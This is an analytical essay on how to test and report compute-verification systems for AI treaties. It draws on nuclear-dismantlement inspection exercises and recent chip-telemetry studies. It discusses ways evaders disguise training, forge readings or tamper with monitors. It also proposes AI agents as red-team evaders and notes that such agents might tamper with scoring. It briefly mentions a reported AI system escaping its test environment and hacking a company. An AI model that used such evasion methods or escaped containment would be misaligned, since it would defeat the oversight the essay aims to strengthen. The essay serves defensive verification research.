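Staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, had doubted the test's value from the start. In the commission's *Project Cloud Gap Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1967), they argued that it had produced few surprises. They also said it hardly mattered whether the weapons were real, because the proposal required each side to hand over an agreed amount of nuclear material. The agency, by contrast, recommended another thorough trial before any treaty inspection, in the same buildings and with the same types of weapon, because FT-34 had shown that planners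 could not anticipate every problem.

The commission's staff were probably right that the conflict between access and secrecy was predictable, but only running the test could reveal the error rates. If only the quantity of material mattered, the laboratory results were more worrying than the judgments about weapons. Inspectors analysed uranium and plutonium samples in laboratories that the host controlled, where staff secretly altered equipment or substituted materials. The inspectors caught seven of the 187 evasions, or about 4%.

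Even that figure is a poor guide to future detection. Three of the seven detections resulted from one fault in equipment that the organisers had modified, and another from a technician's careless remark. After the organisers corrected both problems, a final team of three professional scientists faced 12 evasions and detected none.

Specialists later estimated that a host could make uranium appear to contain about 5% more of the useful isotope than it did. The United States had offered to transfer 60,000 kilograms, so an overstatement of that size would leave the transfer nearly 2,900 kilograms short. The agency's remedy was to analyse samples only in a laboratory that the inspectors fully controlled. AI verifiers who want to re-run declared work in a trusted facility apply the same principle. A classifier that relies on readings from the prover's own chips is closer to the arrangement that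 failed in 1967.

Later experience has supported the finding about access. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, a 2019 experimental study, notes that past treaties lacked a reliable way to verify that warheads were dismantled and focused on missiles and bombers instead. Yet Aftergood, in *Once Upon a Time the US Led the World*, calls the test "scarcely a footnote" in the history of nuclear weapons.

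### A pass on a stand-in

One response to the conflict between access and secrecy is to let an instrument measure a secret object but report only a yes or no. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that used neutron beams to check whether two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. This works like laying a photographic negative over its positive. The host loads the detectors in advance with the negative of the pattern that a genuine object should produce. If the object under test matches, the two patterns add up to an even field, which shows the inspector only that they agree.

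Philippe and colleagues claimed only that such a technique could form the basis of a verification system. They used metal objects instead of warheads, which made the experiment safe and publishable, but it didn't test the technique on real warheads or against mismatches prepared by a hostile government. The 2019 study used a different neutron method that compares isotopes, the variants of an element, as well as shape. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, from 2023, reports that an optimal protocol still isn't fully worked out. The 2016 result therefore still demonstrates the principle, but it doesn't yet show that the method works in deployment.

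A comparison also needs a genuine object to compare with. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, a simulation study from 2018, assumes that inspectors have already authenticated a reference. If the host supplies a fake as the reference and matching fakes afterwards, every comparison will succeed.

The British and Norwegian exercises had the same problem. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a mock inspection in Norway in June 2009. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a nuclear power called Torland. British experts played inspectors from non-nuclear Luvania, who followed one of Torland's bombs through dismantlement. The exercise used a cobalt source in place of plutonium so that neither side would reveal or learn anything about real weapons.

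The inspectors used seals, cameras, radiation monitors and an "information barrier", a detector that shows a green light if a sealed container holds the declared material and a red light if it doesn't. They used the detector four times, and each time it confirmed that the container held cobalt. They reported high confidence that the declared objects had moved through the declared process.

But nobody played a cheat, so the test could not show whether the barrier would catch one. The two governments acknowledge "obvious weaknesses" in the technology, the procedures and the host's security, and say that none of the measures could confirm that the object was the declared weapon. They also suggest developing a way to measure confidence. FT-34 used fakes and kept a record of which weapons were real, which made it possible to calculate error rates. The 2009 exercise could show only how confident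 the participants felt, and that may have depended as much on the host's courtesy as on the inspection.

### Disputes, leaks and mistakes

The UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors* (2012) describes a follow-up exercise in December 2010 that showed how much the host's attitude can change an inspection. This time the UK played Torland at one of its own weapons sites, and Norwegians played the inspectors. The paperwork was unchanged, but the organisers told the hosts to put security first and to react to requests instead of offering help.

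The hosts refused to provide maps, allow satellite positioning or let the inspectors watch any transport. They insisted on supplying and operating all the equipment, and they limited each visit to four inspectors and 75 minutes. They cited safety, because the building was subject to rules on explosives and radiation, but they also wanted a visit that was easier to control. Inspectors would have struggled to tell how much of the restriction was necessary. Data-centre operators could similarly cite electrical safety, customers' privacy or the cost of interruptions, and an evader could use the same arguments as an honest company.

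The inspectors then lost much of their time because the two sides had not defined the word "facility". The inspectors had understood it to mean the room with the container, while the hosts meant the whole building, so changing into protective clothing counted towards the 75 minutes. An AI treaty would need to define carefully what counts as a "cluster", a "training run" or an "idle" chip.

The organisers conclude that a cooperative host can make inspection easier and increase confidence. The comparison supports this, but it can't isolate the effect of the host's attitude, because the countries, the site and the inspectors' task also changed. Greater confidence is not always justified, since a host trying to evade detection would also have good reason to be friendly. In 2009, relations grew friendlier as the work went on, and the two governments thought this could build trust but might weaken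 professional detachment.

**Leaks** often came from things nobody had considered secret. In FT-34, inspectors deduced classified facts from empty shipping containers that were unclassified when stored separately from the weapons. One team collected a tiny radioactive sample in a work area staff had already cleaned, and analysis of the sample revealed another secret. The inspectors detected only about 56% of the classified information in front of them, so asking them afterwards what they had learned would have missed much of the leak. At the 2009 exercise, inspectors sometimes outnumbered the host's staff and had the chance to take measurements unsupervised.

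For AI, this means reviewing each sensor separately may underestimate what a verifier can learn. Data on power use, network traffic and working hours might each seem harmless, but together they could reveal when a company is preparing a new model or how large the model is. Most of the chip experiments measured what the verifier could detect, but not what else it could learn from the same readings.

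Mistakes were ordinary but sometimes large. During FT-34, inspectors tried to match the weight of the weapons that went in with the weight of the materials that came out. Unreliable scales, inconsistent units and copying errors left as much as 800 pounds unexplained in one batch. That was about 3% of the batch's weight, but equal to about 93% of the nuclear material recovered from it.

Compute accounting could go wrong in the same way. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, an unexplained 3% would be 3,000 chips. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second each, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in just over a year. A register that looks 97% accurate could therefore miss an entire forbidden run. The agency advised weighing the nuclear material separately, on more sensitive scales. A verifier could likewise check the largest groups of connected chips more strictly than the rest.

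The British and Norwegian teams also had problems with seals that did not involve tampering. In 2009, some seals peeled off painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. In 2010, inspectors chose their seals at random so that the hosts could not prepare them. This worked as planned, but both sides then lost sight of the seals before anyone attached them, which removed much of the value of choosing at random.

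Such failures appear only when people carry out the whole procedure under realistic limits on time and staff. The exercise can also include negotiating the procedure. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes a separate British and American exercise in 2010 and 2011, in which two fictional countries had to agree on measuring equipment and a monitoring protocol before the inspection began. The engineers who tested AI detectors on rented chips made all these choices themselves, without having to negotiate with another party.

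### Where the comparison with AI chips breaks down

The car study depended on access that AI verifiers lack. A university could obtain a Volkswagen and drive it on a public road without the company's permission, but nobody can test a rival state's data centre without that state's permission. A fault in one car's software was also likely to affect every car with the same software, whereas owners of identical chips can run different programs on them.

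A warhead inspector tries to identify an object, but an AI inspector usually wants to know what a machine did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that a cluster of GPUs can train both medical models and cyberweapons, so even a perfect version of the 2016 neutron comparison, applied to chips, would show only that the hardware was the declared type. Computation also leaves no equivalent of the plutonium that remains after a weapon is dismantled, and chips that trained a forbidden model look the same as before.

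AI may be easier to verify in another respect, because inspectors can re-run a sample of declared computation in a trusted facility and compare the results, whereas they can't rebuild a warhead to check a declaration. This could provide the independent reference that the British and Norwegian inspectors lacked, as long as the records are complete enough to reproduce the work. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that cryptography could help verify computation on a very large scale while protecting secrets. They expect that states could verify rules about work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their judgement is about designs, and no exercise comparable to FT-34 has yet tested it.

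Results for AI will also go out of date sooner. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the 1997 inspection procedures for chemical weapons still largely apply, while AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. FT-34 remains informative because the conflict between access and secrecy has changed little since 1967. But an error rate measured on today's chips and training methods may be out of date before a treaty is negotiated.

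Staffing may also be harder. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so a treaty body would struggle to recruit people who know the newest systems. FT-34 suggests this might matter less than it seems, since specialists did no better than military officers with the same information, and professional scientists missed every evasion in a laboratory they didn't control. But those inspectors were looking for known kinds of weapon and material. An AI inspector may have to judge code and training methods that did not exist when the treaty was signed, so expertise could matter more.

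## What would a more demanding testbed need?

No test of AI verification has yet had the resources of FT-34, a 1967 American weapons exercise, but several groups were working on more ambitious facilities in 2026. Their own documents describe plans more than results, and two of the groups are companies that develop the technology they want to test.

### Facilities planned or under construction

Lucid Computing, a startup, is setting up what it calls an adversarial testbed at a government-funded research institute in Europe. It plans to fit monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, while the institute's ordinary jobs run on them. The equipment has to support claims about where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. A device inside the cluster will compare the readings with the operator's signed list of jobs and issue a receipt, without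 keeping a copy of the network traffic.

Lucid writes in one place that it is operating the testbed and in another that the project is just starting. It expects to have a working 16-chip system by the end of the 18-month project, so the system probably does not exist yet. Lucid names neither the institute nor the project's funders. The company has a commercial interest in the outcome because it is developing the location checks and power readings that the attackers will try to defeat.

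A weak system could meet Lucid's targets. One is an error of at most 10% when estimating computation from power on H100 benchmarks. The V100 estimator came close to that on honest work, but one evasion made its estimate 41% too low. Another is to repair every serious security flaw the attackers find, which Lucid would meet if they found none. Lucid also aims to detect relocated chips and traffic above an agreed limit, but it sets no detection rate or false-positive rate for either.

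Lucid Labs' *Lab Access Program* offers researchers free use of one cabinet in a data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they agree to publish what they learn. The cabinet has room for instruments and a connection to Lucid's research equipment. Lucid warns that this is not a full AI training cluster. The site has none of the fast links that large training runs need, and Lucid is considering whether to add GPUs but does not guarantee them. Researchers could find out whether a sensor fits around real cables, or how an inspection would work around maintenance, but could not measure the power or traffic of a large training run.

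Amodo, the Sheffield firm that measured network fingerprinting, is building a pilot that re-runs AI work to check an operator's declarations. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the pilot combines network taps with a method called DiFR on a rack of H200 chips. Re-running the same request on a language model can produce slightly different numbers, and DiFR checks the declared answer despite those differences. Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, does not name the pilot's funders in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. He admits the firm's commercial interest, saying it is "talking our own book", and thinks every AI data centre in the world might eventually use such equipment.

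Amodo has also published a status report on the engineering needed for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development together. According to *Fides*, an open-source software testbed based on the same proposal, the report grades 17 areas of work. Four are active, six have not started, seven are not on track and one is uncertain. These counts add up to 18, not 17, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The active areas include methods for checking a re-run calculation. According to Lucid, neither physical security nor the protection of the servers that would do the re-running is on track.

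A firm that builds this equipment benefits from a report that shows much remains to be built, but other evidence suggests that the field is small. Milton estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million, and perhaps only £5–10 million, on technical verification for international AI agreements, and that about 15 engineers work on it full time. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one type of secure processor, with another $2–10 million expected for related hardware in 2025.

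Rahman's next project is much cheaper. He wants to repeat the experiments on disguised training with sensors outside the chip, because an evader who controls the computer could feed the existing classifier false readings. His proposal on Manifund, a website where researchers raise charitable funding, lists about $13,100 of equipment, including six RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards, a thermal camera, microphones, temperature and magnetic sensors, and a coil that measures the current in a cable. Manifund has approved the proposal, and a research fellow is assembling the hardware. Rahman mentions no product to sell, but he has an obvious interest in fixing his own classifier's main weakness.

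The experiment could show that sound, heat and magnetic fields carry enough information to recognise training. But six cards on a frame are much easier to listen to than thousands of chips in a noisy hall. Consumer cards were also a poor basis for setting thresholds on data-centre chips, so someone would still have to repeat the work in a real server rack.

### Attackers with a reason to keep trying

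In the published evasion tests, the people who built the detector also attacked it. Lucid plans to separate the two jobs. The host institute will write the test plan without showing it to Lucid. Before testing starts, both will agree to publish the results, whether good or bad. This guards against the blind spots and mixed motives of people who attack their own detector.

Payment matters because a volunteer may stop when the obvious ideas run out, which happens quickly. The security industry already uses paid testers. Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group (2023) to spend August and September of that year examining Caliptra, a component that helps data-centre chips confirm that their software is genuine. A treaty would need a harsher test than most commercial reviews. Baker and colleagues point out that a chip's designer, manufacturer, owner and user might all work together against a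 treaty verifier, whereas security specialists can usually trust at least one of them.

A prize for evasion brings in more people, and the organiser pays only for success. But an unclaimed prize is weak evidence that a detector works if the prize was too small to justify a serious attempt. If an attempt costs $20,000 and has a 5% chance of succeeding, it makes financial sense only for a prize above $400,000. A $10,000 prize might go unclaimed because the detector is strong or because nobody capable tried. The documentation for *Fides* refers to an open competition by the Compute Verification Project on making workload classifiers hard to fool. Such contests suit software better than equipment that entrants would have to visit.

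### Physical access, larger clusters and real work

Most experiments do not let the evader attack the sensors. Lucid's red team will be allowed to, and its attacks will include false power readings, substituted firmware, forged identity checks and physical tampering. Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on the readings being genuine, and this tests that assumption. It also costs more, because attackers damage equipment and the operator of a live cluster will not let them break everything.

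Two connected servers are enough to test links between machines, which Rahman and Tajdari could not do. They also allow tests of disguised training with a model split by layers across machines, a method that has been neglected in the published evasion tests. A two-server trial would reveal much less about installation. If every eight-chip server needed its own set of monitoring devices, a site with 100,000 chips would need 12,500 sets. If installers made a dangerous mistake on one set in a thousand, the trial would almost certainly miss the problem, but the full site would have about 12 weak points. Lucid acknowledges that nobody has solved the step from two servers to 100,000 chips, and considers installation one of the hardest parts.

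Running real jobs during the test also helps to estimate the unknown false-positive rate on work that nobody selected for the experiment. The institute's jobs may resemble those on MIT's cluster more than those of a chatbot with millions of users, so the results would apply most directly to research computing. Milton suggests also using Isambard, a British supercomputer, and data centres in the areas the British government has designated for AI development. A leading AI company's cluster would be more informative still, but the company would have to accept the risk to its secrets and its service.

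### Blind trials and combined mechanisms

In a blind trial, a referee decides at random when the operator cheats, and the inspectors don't know which periods are honest. The British and Norwegian exercise of 2009 included no cheating, so it could not measure detection. Blind trials can measure it, but they take time. One trial a week for 18 months gives about 78 trials. If the operator cheats in half of them and the inspectors catch all 39 violations, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

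Like the many fakes in FT-34, cheating half the time would also make inspectors more alert than under a treaty. If the operator cheated in only one week out of 20, the same 18 months would contain about four violations, too few to estimate a detection rate. A testbed could avoid this problem by running thousands of automated trials of the detector and using slow, realistic trials only to test the people who interpret its alarms. Lucid's institute will keep its test plan secret from the company, but Lucid does not specify whether the people who watch for alarms will know that an attack is under way.

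Testing mechanisms together shows whether the same evasion can defeat more than one of them. If two monitors each miss 20% of violations, only 4% escape both when the misses are unrelated, but 20% do when both monitors miss the same violations. *Fides* used simulated records of chip activity and found that random checks had about a 46% chance of exposing a small amount of hidden training in each period. Requiring a cryptographic proof that the record contained no forbidden operations exposed it in all 20 trials. But both methods check the same record, so neither would catch an evader who kept the training out of it.

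Lucid's design has a similar dependence. One small controller establishes each server's identity and signs its power readings, so an attacker who controlled it could undermine two of the three claims. Lucid expects other parts of the system, such as the network records, to expose the attack, but only a test of the whole system can show whether they would. MIRI's draft keeps the security-critical parts small and separates the equipment that collects evidence from the equipment that evaluates it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* adds repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical monitoring. These safeguards are meant to cover each other's weaknesses, so they also have to be tested together.

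### From pilots to adoption

Baker and colleagues propose a sequence in which developers build and pilot a system, world-class attackers then try to break it, and manufacturers and governments adopt it only afterwards. They propose this order because the organisations needed for the later steps have little time to spare, and an intelligence agency's best people should not be looking for mistakes that a student could find.

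For the second step, they suggest either an international competition organised by NIST, the American standards agency, or red-teaming by intelligence agencies. These would find different things, because a competition draws on many people and can make its results public, while an agency can spend years on one target and use methods that nobody outside knows. Lucid's project would combine the first two steps by having an outside red team attack a pilot. Lucid promises "world class security experts" but does not name them, so outsiders can't yet judge how strong the attack will be.

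The main drawback of the sequence is that the strongest attackers join late. If they find a flaw in a feature built into chips, the manufacturer may need years to replace it. These attackers could reduce the risk by reviewing designs on paper before anyone builds them, which takes much less of their time than a full exercise.

Milton wants Britain's AI Security Institute to start sooner by reviewing Amodo's pilot and trying to disguise training as inference. He also proposes joint experiments with companies and other governments, modelled on the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. His firm would benefit from these proposals, and he does not report that the institute has agreed to them.

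### What a state would keep secret

Milton thinks early development should be public but that red-teaming will need people with the skills of a national cyber agency. A student can publish every detail of a successful evasion, but an agency usually would not, because the same method might work against other targets or against data centres in its own country, and publishing would reveal how much the agency knows.

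If an intelligence agency joined Lucid's red team, it could probably publish which claim it tested and whether the system withstood the attack. It would be more reluctant to reveal how many people it used, how long they worked and what they tried, which outsiders need to know to judge a failed attack. Lucid would therefore find it difficult to keep its promise to publish negative findings.

A verdict without supporting evidence is also hard to trust. A government testing a detector that a treaty will later place in its own data centres could find a flaw, report that the detector is sound, and save the flaw for later use. A rival therefore has more reason to believe a reported failure than a reported pass. To avoid relying on the other's verdict, each side could run its own secret attacks before deciding whether to accept the detector.

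Baker and colleagues suggest that some details of a verification system should be open to public review while others stay confidential, so that evaders face both known and unknown checks.

### AI agents as cheap evaders

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a programming environment. It could alter a training job, run it, check whether the detector flagged it and try again. No published test of AI verification appears to have used an agent as the evader. *Fides* comes closest. Its tests include automated searches for ways around its checks, but those searches follow fixed rules and do not devise new approaches. Baker and colleagues consider agents only as auditors for the verifier, which could design new tests during an audit and then have their memories wiped to protect the operator's secrets.

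The computing would be cheap. Rahman and Tajdari's runs took an average of five GPU-minutes each, so an agent could make 3,000 attempts in about 250 GPU-hours. At $10 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $2,500, plus the cost of running the agent. If one idea in a thousand defeats the detector, an agent that tries 3,000 independent ideas has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works.

A single model would tend to return to similar ideas, so its attempts would not be independent. Researchers could use several models and give them different starting points. They would also need to define success strictly, because an agent rewarded only for avoiding alarms might produce a training run that teaches its model nothing, or tamper with the scoring program. The test should require the hidden run to train a useful model on real text within a fixed budget, and a person should check each apparent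 success. Agents also can't open a server or lay a cable, so an agent's failure reveals little about physical attacks.

Milton mentions that OpenAI announced in 2026 that one of its systems had broken out of its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. A testbed that uses agents therefore also needs a budget for containing them.

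## How should the findings be reported?

Many policymakers who hear about a verification experiment will read only the abstract or conclusion of the report. Two reports from 2026 disclose their limits candidly, but each omits the most serious one from its abstract.

### Headlines and limitations in two reports

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried limiting network traffic between two servers. They write in their abstract that the limit "withstands basic subversion attempts", including the low-communication training method DiLoCo. In a later list of drawbacks, they call it "trivially spoofable in this implementation" because the monitor is software on the prover's own machines, and they add that an average developer could mask violations without much effort.

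The two statements are consistent because they assume different evaders. In the abstract, the evader changes how it trains but leaves the monitor alone, while in the list of drawbacks it falsifies the monitor's reports. A specialist can work this out, but a policymaker would probably assume that "subversion" includes tampering with the monitor. The plural "attempts" also suggests that more was tried than a single evasion method, which the paper later describes as "naive".

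Sarbakysh and Moskvin also make two claims in their report that are hard to reconcile. They list "immediately deployable" among the advantages, but say in their plans for future work that the implementation is "not viable for production". They explain that they relaxed security to make the method easy to adopt as a voluntary measure within one country, where an operator may have less reason to lie. Quoting only "immediately deployable" leaves out that condition.

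The paper is commendably open about its weaknesses. Its abstract mentions "multiple major downsides" and a lack of realism, and a note above the abstract describes the work as a starting point. The paper also lists nine drawbacks, starting with spoofing, followed by seven limitations of the experiments.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* begins its conclusion by calling the monitoring of chip readings "a viable mechanism for compute governance". The next paragraph says that this depends on secure hardware, which current chips lack. The abstract reports the classifier's 98.2% accuracy but doesn't mention this requirement. The appendix on limitations lists it third of six, after the small size of the machines and the lack of custom low-level code.

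Rahman and Tajdari include in their abstract the unflattering result that the classifier caught only 43–87% of the hardest unfamiliar disguises. But those figures are for the classifier they rebuilt after the white-box round, and the low of 6% from before the rebuild appears only in the body. They also call defenders "structurally favored" in the conclusion, but in the appendix they leave open whether an evader who can examine the classifier will always be able to beat it.

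A policymaker would probably conclude from this paper that chip monitoring is viable and might fund a monitoring programme. The paper's argument better supports funding secure hardware first, and Rahman and Tajdari write that the problem now moves from machine learning to hardware security.

### A form for a bounded claim

A bounded claim states a result and the conditions under which the researchers obtained it. For a verification experiment, the claim needs six parts. The table shows them for the telemetry study.

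| Part | What to state | In the telemetry study |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What the verifier measures and how it reaches a verdict | A classifier judges 30-second windows of nine chip readings |
| Setting | Chips, workloads and length of runs | One machine at a time, with up to eight Nvidia GPUs, mostly for a few minutes |
| Evader | Who played it, what it knew and what it controlled | The classifier's two designers, using ordinary PyTorch code, with no power to alter the readings |
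| Effort | People, working hours, money and number of different ideas | Two people, 20 families of evasion and 421 disguised runs, but no figure for working hours |
| Worst result | Lowest detection rate, with the false-positive rate | 6% against a classifier the evader had examined, and 43% against a rebuilt one that had not seen the family. About 3% of permitted windows flagged |
| Untested conditions | The changes most likely to reverse the result | Forged readings, several connected machines, custom low-level code and services with many users at once |

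In this form, the paper's headline could read:

> A classifier that uses nine readings from Nvidia chips detected between 43% and 100% of training hidden by new kinds of disguise, depending on the disguise. It wrongly flagged about 3% of permitted activity. When the evader could examine the classifier, the detection rate was as low as 6% for some disguises. The classifier's designers played the evader on single machines and could not falsify the readings. The operator of a real data centre could falsify them on current chips, so the method depends on more secure hardware.

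This is much longer than the original 11-word sentence, but it still fits in an abstract. It also separates what the experiment measured from what someone else would have to build.

Narrowing a claim in this way can remove a flaw from a study without new experiments. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls. They recorded a pitfall as absent if a paper's authors had limited their claims to allow for it. Similarly, a test on four chips is sound evidence about those chips, and a problem arises only when its authors or readers apply the result to a data centre.

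### The numbers to report

An average detection rate depends on which evasions the researchers include. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught an average of 93.8% of held-out evasion across the 14 single-chip families that didn't use white-box access. Adding four multi-chip families, for which it caught nearly all evasion, raises the average to 95.2%, although the classifier is no better at catching the other 14. Reports should therefore include the detection rate for the family caught least often, as well as the average.

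Researchers should report the sample size behind their worst result. The family with a 59% detection rate, for example, contains only one variant. The lowest of 20 uncertain estimates is also likely to be somewhat too low by chance. They can correct for this by retesting the worst family with new runs and reporting both results.

Reports should state both how well a classifier detects evasions that were in its training data and how well it detects evasions that were not, as Rahman and Tajdari do. Even partial overlap between training and test data can raise a score considerably. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) deliberately included 20% of their test data in the material used to train a language model. The model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.08 to 0.11.

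Accuracy can also hide a failure that the detection rate would show. Arp and colleagues trained detectors of malicious Android apps on a dataset in which the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores. They then repeated the test with both kinds from Google's store. One detector's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, but the share of malicious apps it caught fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. It had partly learned to recognise where an app came from, and the web address of Google's store was among its five strongest signs that an app was harmless. A classifier of chip readings could make a similar mistake if, for example, most of the inference runs came from one rented machine.

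**Confidence intervals** should account for repeated runs. Rahman and Tajdari report a false-positive rate of 3.06% without an interval, and neither their windows nor their repeated runs of a workload are independent. The table shows how wide a 95% interval would be under three assumptions about what counts as an independent observation, using the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions.

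| Independent unit | Permitted units in the dataset | 95% interval around 3.06% |
|---|---|---|
| Window | About 12,300 | 2.8–3.4% |
| Run | 537 | 1.9–4.9% |
| Workload | Just under 60 | 0.8–11% |

The second row assumes that the classifier gets all the windows in a run right or all of them wrong, and the third assumes the same for all the runs of a workload. Real errors are probably less uniform, so the correct interval should be narrower than 0.8–11% but wider than 2.8–3.4%. Researchers who have the data can calculate it by resampling whole workloads. They draw a random set of workloads, allowing repeats, recalculate the rate, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the rate varies.

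Calculating the interval requires a reliable count of workloads. Rahman and Tajdari give the total as 162 in one place, but their two breakdowns by type add up to 152 and 149. The difference hardly changes the interval here, but anyone repeating the analysis would need to know which count is correct. Even a correct interval applies only to permitted work similar to that in the dataset, and it would not include the uncertainty about services with many users.

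**False positives** are easier to judge when reported as the number of alarms at the intended site. A 3.06% rate, for example, would produce millions of flags a day across 100,000 chips. The false-positive rate and the detection rate also need to come from the same detector at the same setting. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator could make their classifier more sensitive by accepting more false alarms, so a detection rate alone means little. Their 3.06% false-positive rate and 43% detection rate come from different versions of the classifier, because the second version had to exclude one family of evasion. The second version's false-positive rate would show how many false alarms the verifier would have to accept to detect 43%.

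**The burden on the evader** should include extra GPU-hours, equipment, working time and any loss in the quality of the hidden model. Average detection rates can hide differences in this burden too. The 11 variants of one family in the telemetry study leave chips idle for between 0% and 95% of the time, and the classifier caught 97.6% of the family on average. A run with 95% idle time takes about 20 times as long as usual, while one with no idle time takes no longer. A graph of detection rate against burden would show whether the evader can escape with little extra burden or only by wasting most of its computing power, and a policymaker would react differently to each.

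### What 100 failed attempts can show

Suppose a red team makes 100 attempts to evade a detector and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero, and a simple calculation gives an upper limit. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

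(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%

For large *n*, the limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit on the success rate is therefore about 3% after 100 failures and about 1% after 300. For small *n*, the full formula is more accurate, and gives 14% for 20 failures and 95% for one. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried one evasion method, so its failure is almost no evidence of how often other methods would fail.

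Attempts are rarely independent. If the red team had ten ideas and tried each with ten different settings, the 100 attempts might provide little more evidence than ten independent ones. The limit would then be about 26%. A report should therefore give the number of distinct ideas as well as the number of runs.

The limit also applies only to attempts like those the team made. The 100 attempts are a sample of what this team could have tried with its skills, equipment and time, so they can't be used to estimate the success rate of a team with other skills or better access.

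A 3% limit is also less reassuring than it sounds. If the true rate were 2.95%, a second team making another 100 attempts of the same kind would have a 95% chance of at least one success. After one success, the evader can stop searching and reuse the method, so the average success rate no longer matters much. The red team could report that two programmers tried ten ideas in 100 runs over three weeks and that none worked, instead of writing that "evasion succeeds less than 3% of the time".

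### Published reporting standards

Researchers in neighbouring fields have already written checklists that cover much of this. Arp and colleagues found at least three of their ten pitfalls in every paper they reviewed, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances. Evertz and colleagues later checked 72 papers on language models and security for nine pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and authors discussed only 15.7% of those present. These reviews looked for specific faults, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the two reports' lists of limitations, but they suggest that reporting limitations so frankly is unusual.

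Two other standards concern reporting more directly. *REFORMS*, by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), lists 32 items that 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on for scientific studies that use machine learning. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is a standard for AI companies that test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

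| Standard | Some of what it requires | Equivalent in a verification testbed |
|---|---|---|
| Arp and colleagues | A precise threat model, usually with an attacker who adapts to the detector, and a discussion of false positives that allows for how rare attacks are | A white-box evader, and the number of false alarms a day at a real site |
| Kapoor and colleagues | The population the claim covers, reasons for excluding data, a way to handle related samples, and contexts where the authors don't expect the result to hold | The kinds of data centre the claim covers, reasons for dropping runs with idle chips, and all runs of one workload on the same side of the split |
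| McCaslin and colleagues | Results that would confirm or rule out a danger, the exact version tested, the number of runs, and what would prove the conclusion wrong | A minimum detection rate, set before the test, below which the researchers would call the detector a failure |
| Evertz and colleagues | The exact version of a model, and evidence before extending a result from one model to another | Chip, driver and firmware versions, and a test on a second type of chip |

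Evertz and colleagues use the term "surrogate fallacy" for drawing conclusions about one system from tests on another that doesn't represent it, such as applying results from a small open model to a large commercial one. This pitfall is especially relevant to small testbeds, which always use surrogates, including old chips, random text and short runs. Using a surrogate is a fallacy only if the researchers assume that it behaves like the real thing without testing that assumption or limiting their claim.

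McCaslin and colleagues also require companies to describe how they tried to bring out a model's abilities. A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that the testers used poor prompts. Similarly, a failed evasion could mean that the mechanism is hard to evade or that the testers used poor methods. Their standard has no item for an evader's costs, so a version for verification would need to add one.

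*STREAM* covers only the quality of reporting, so a weak experiment could satisfy every item, though the weakness would be easier for outsiders to find. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three companies' model reports with the standard, partly to learn which items are hard to follow. The older advice also remains in use. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends reading about the ten pitfalls before designing an experiment, as a better use of a week than further tuning.

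### Releasing code and evasion data

Sarbakysh and Moskvin published their code, the configuration of their servers and instructions for repeating the experiment. Rahman and Tajdari published the source code of every workload, including the disguised ones. Others can now check the results and try new detectors on the same evasions.

Promises to share material later are a poor substitute for releasing it with the paper. In a review cited by Kapoor and colleagues, authors had promised data on request in 1,792 papers but did not provide it for 1,669 of those papers. Kapoor and colleagues also report that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, introduced a checklist encouraging authors to submit code. The share of papers with code and data then rose from about half to more than 75%, though other changes in the field may have contributed.

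Publishing evasions could also help evaders. A state could probably rediscover most of the methods in these studies, so publication would save it some time but not give it a new ability. A cloud customer with little money or expertise could gain more. Publication also helps verifiers, because the telemetry classifier detected every family of evasion once it was trained on examples. But an evader can learn from the same examples which methods the verifier expects, and look for others.

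When to publish a way of evading a detector depends largely on how quickly the verifier can respond. Software can change within days, but a flaw in a chip may remain for years. No treaty relies on any of these detectors yet, so publishing an evasion now does little immediate harm and gives designers time to fix the weakness. The case for delay is stronger once a detector is in use, as with security flaws in other software.

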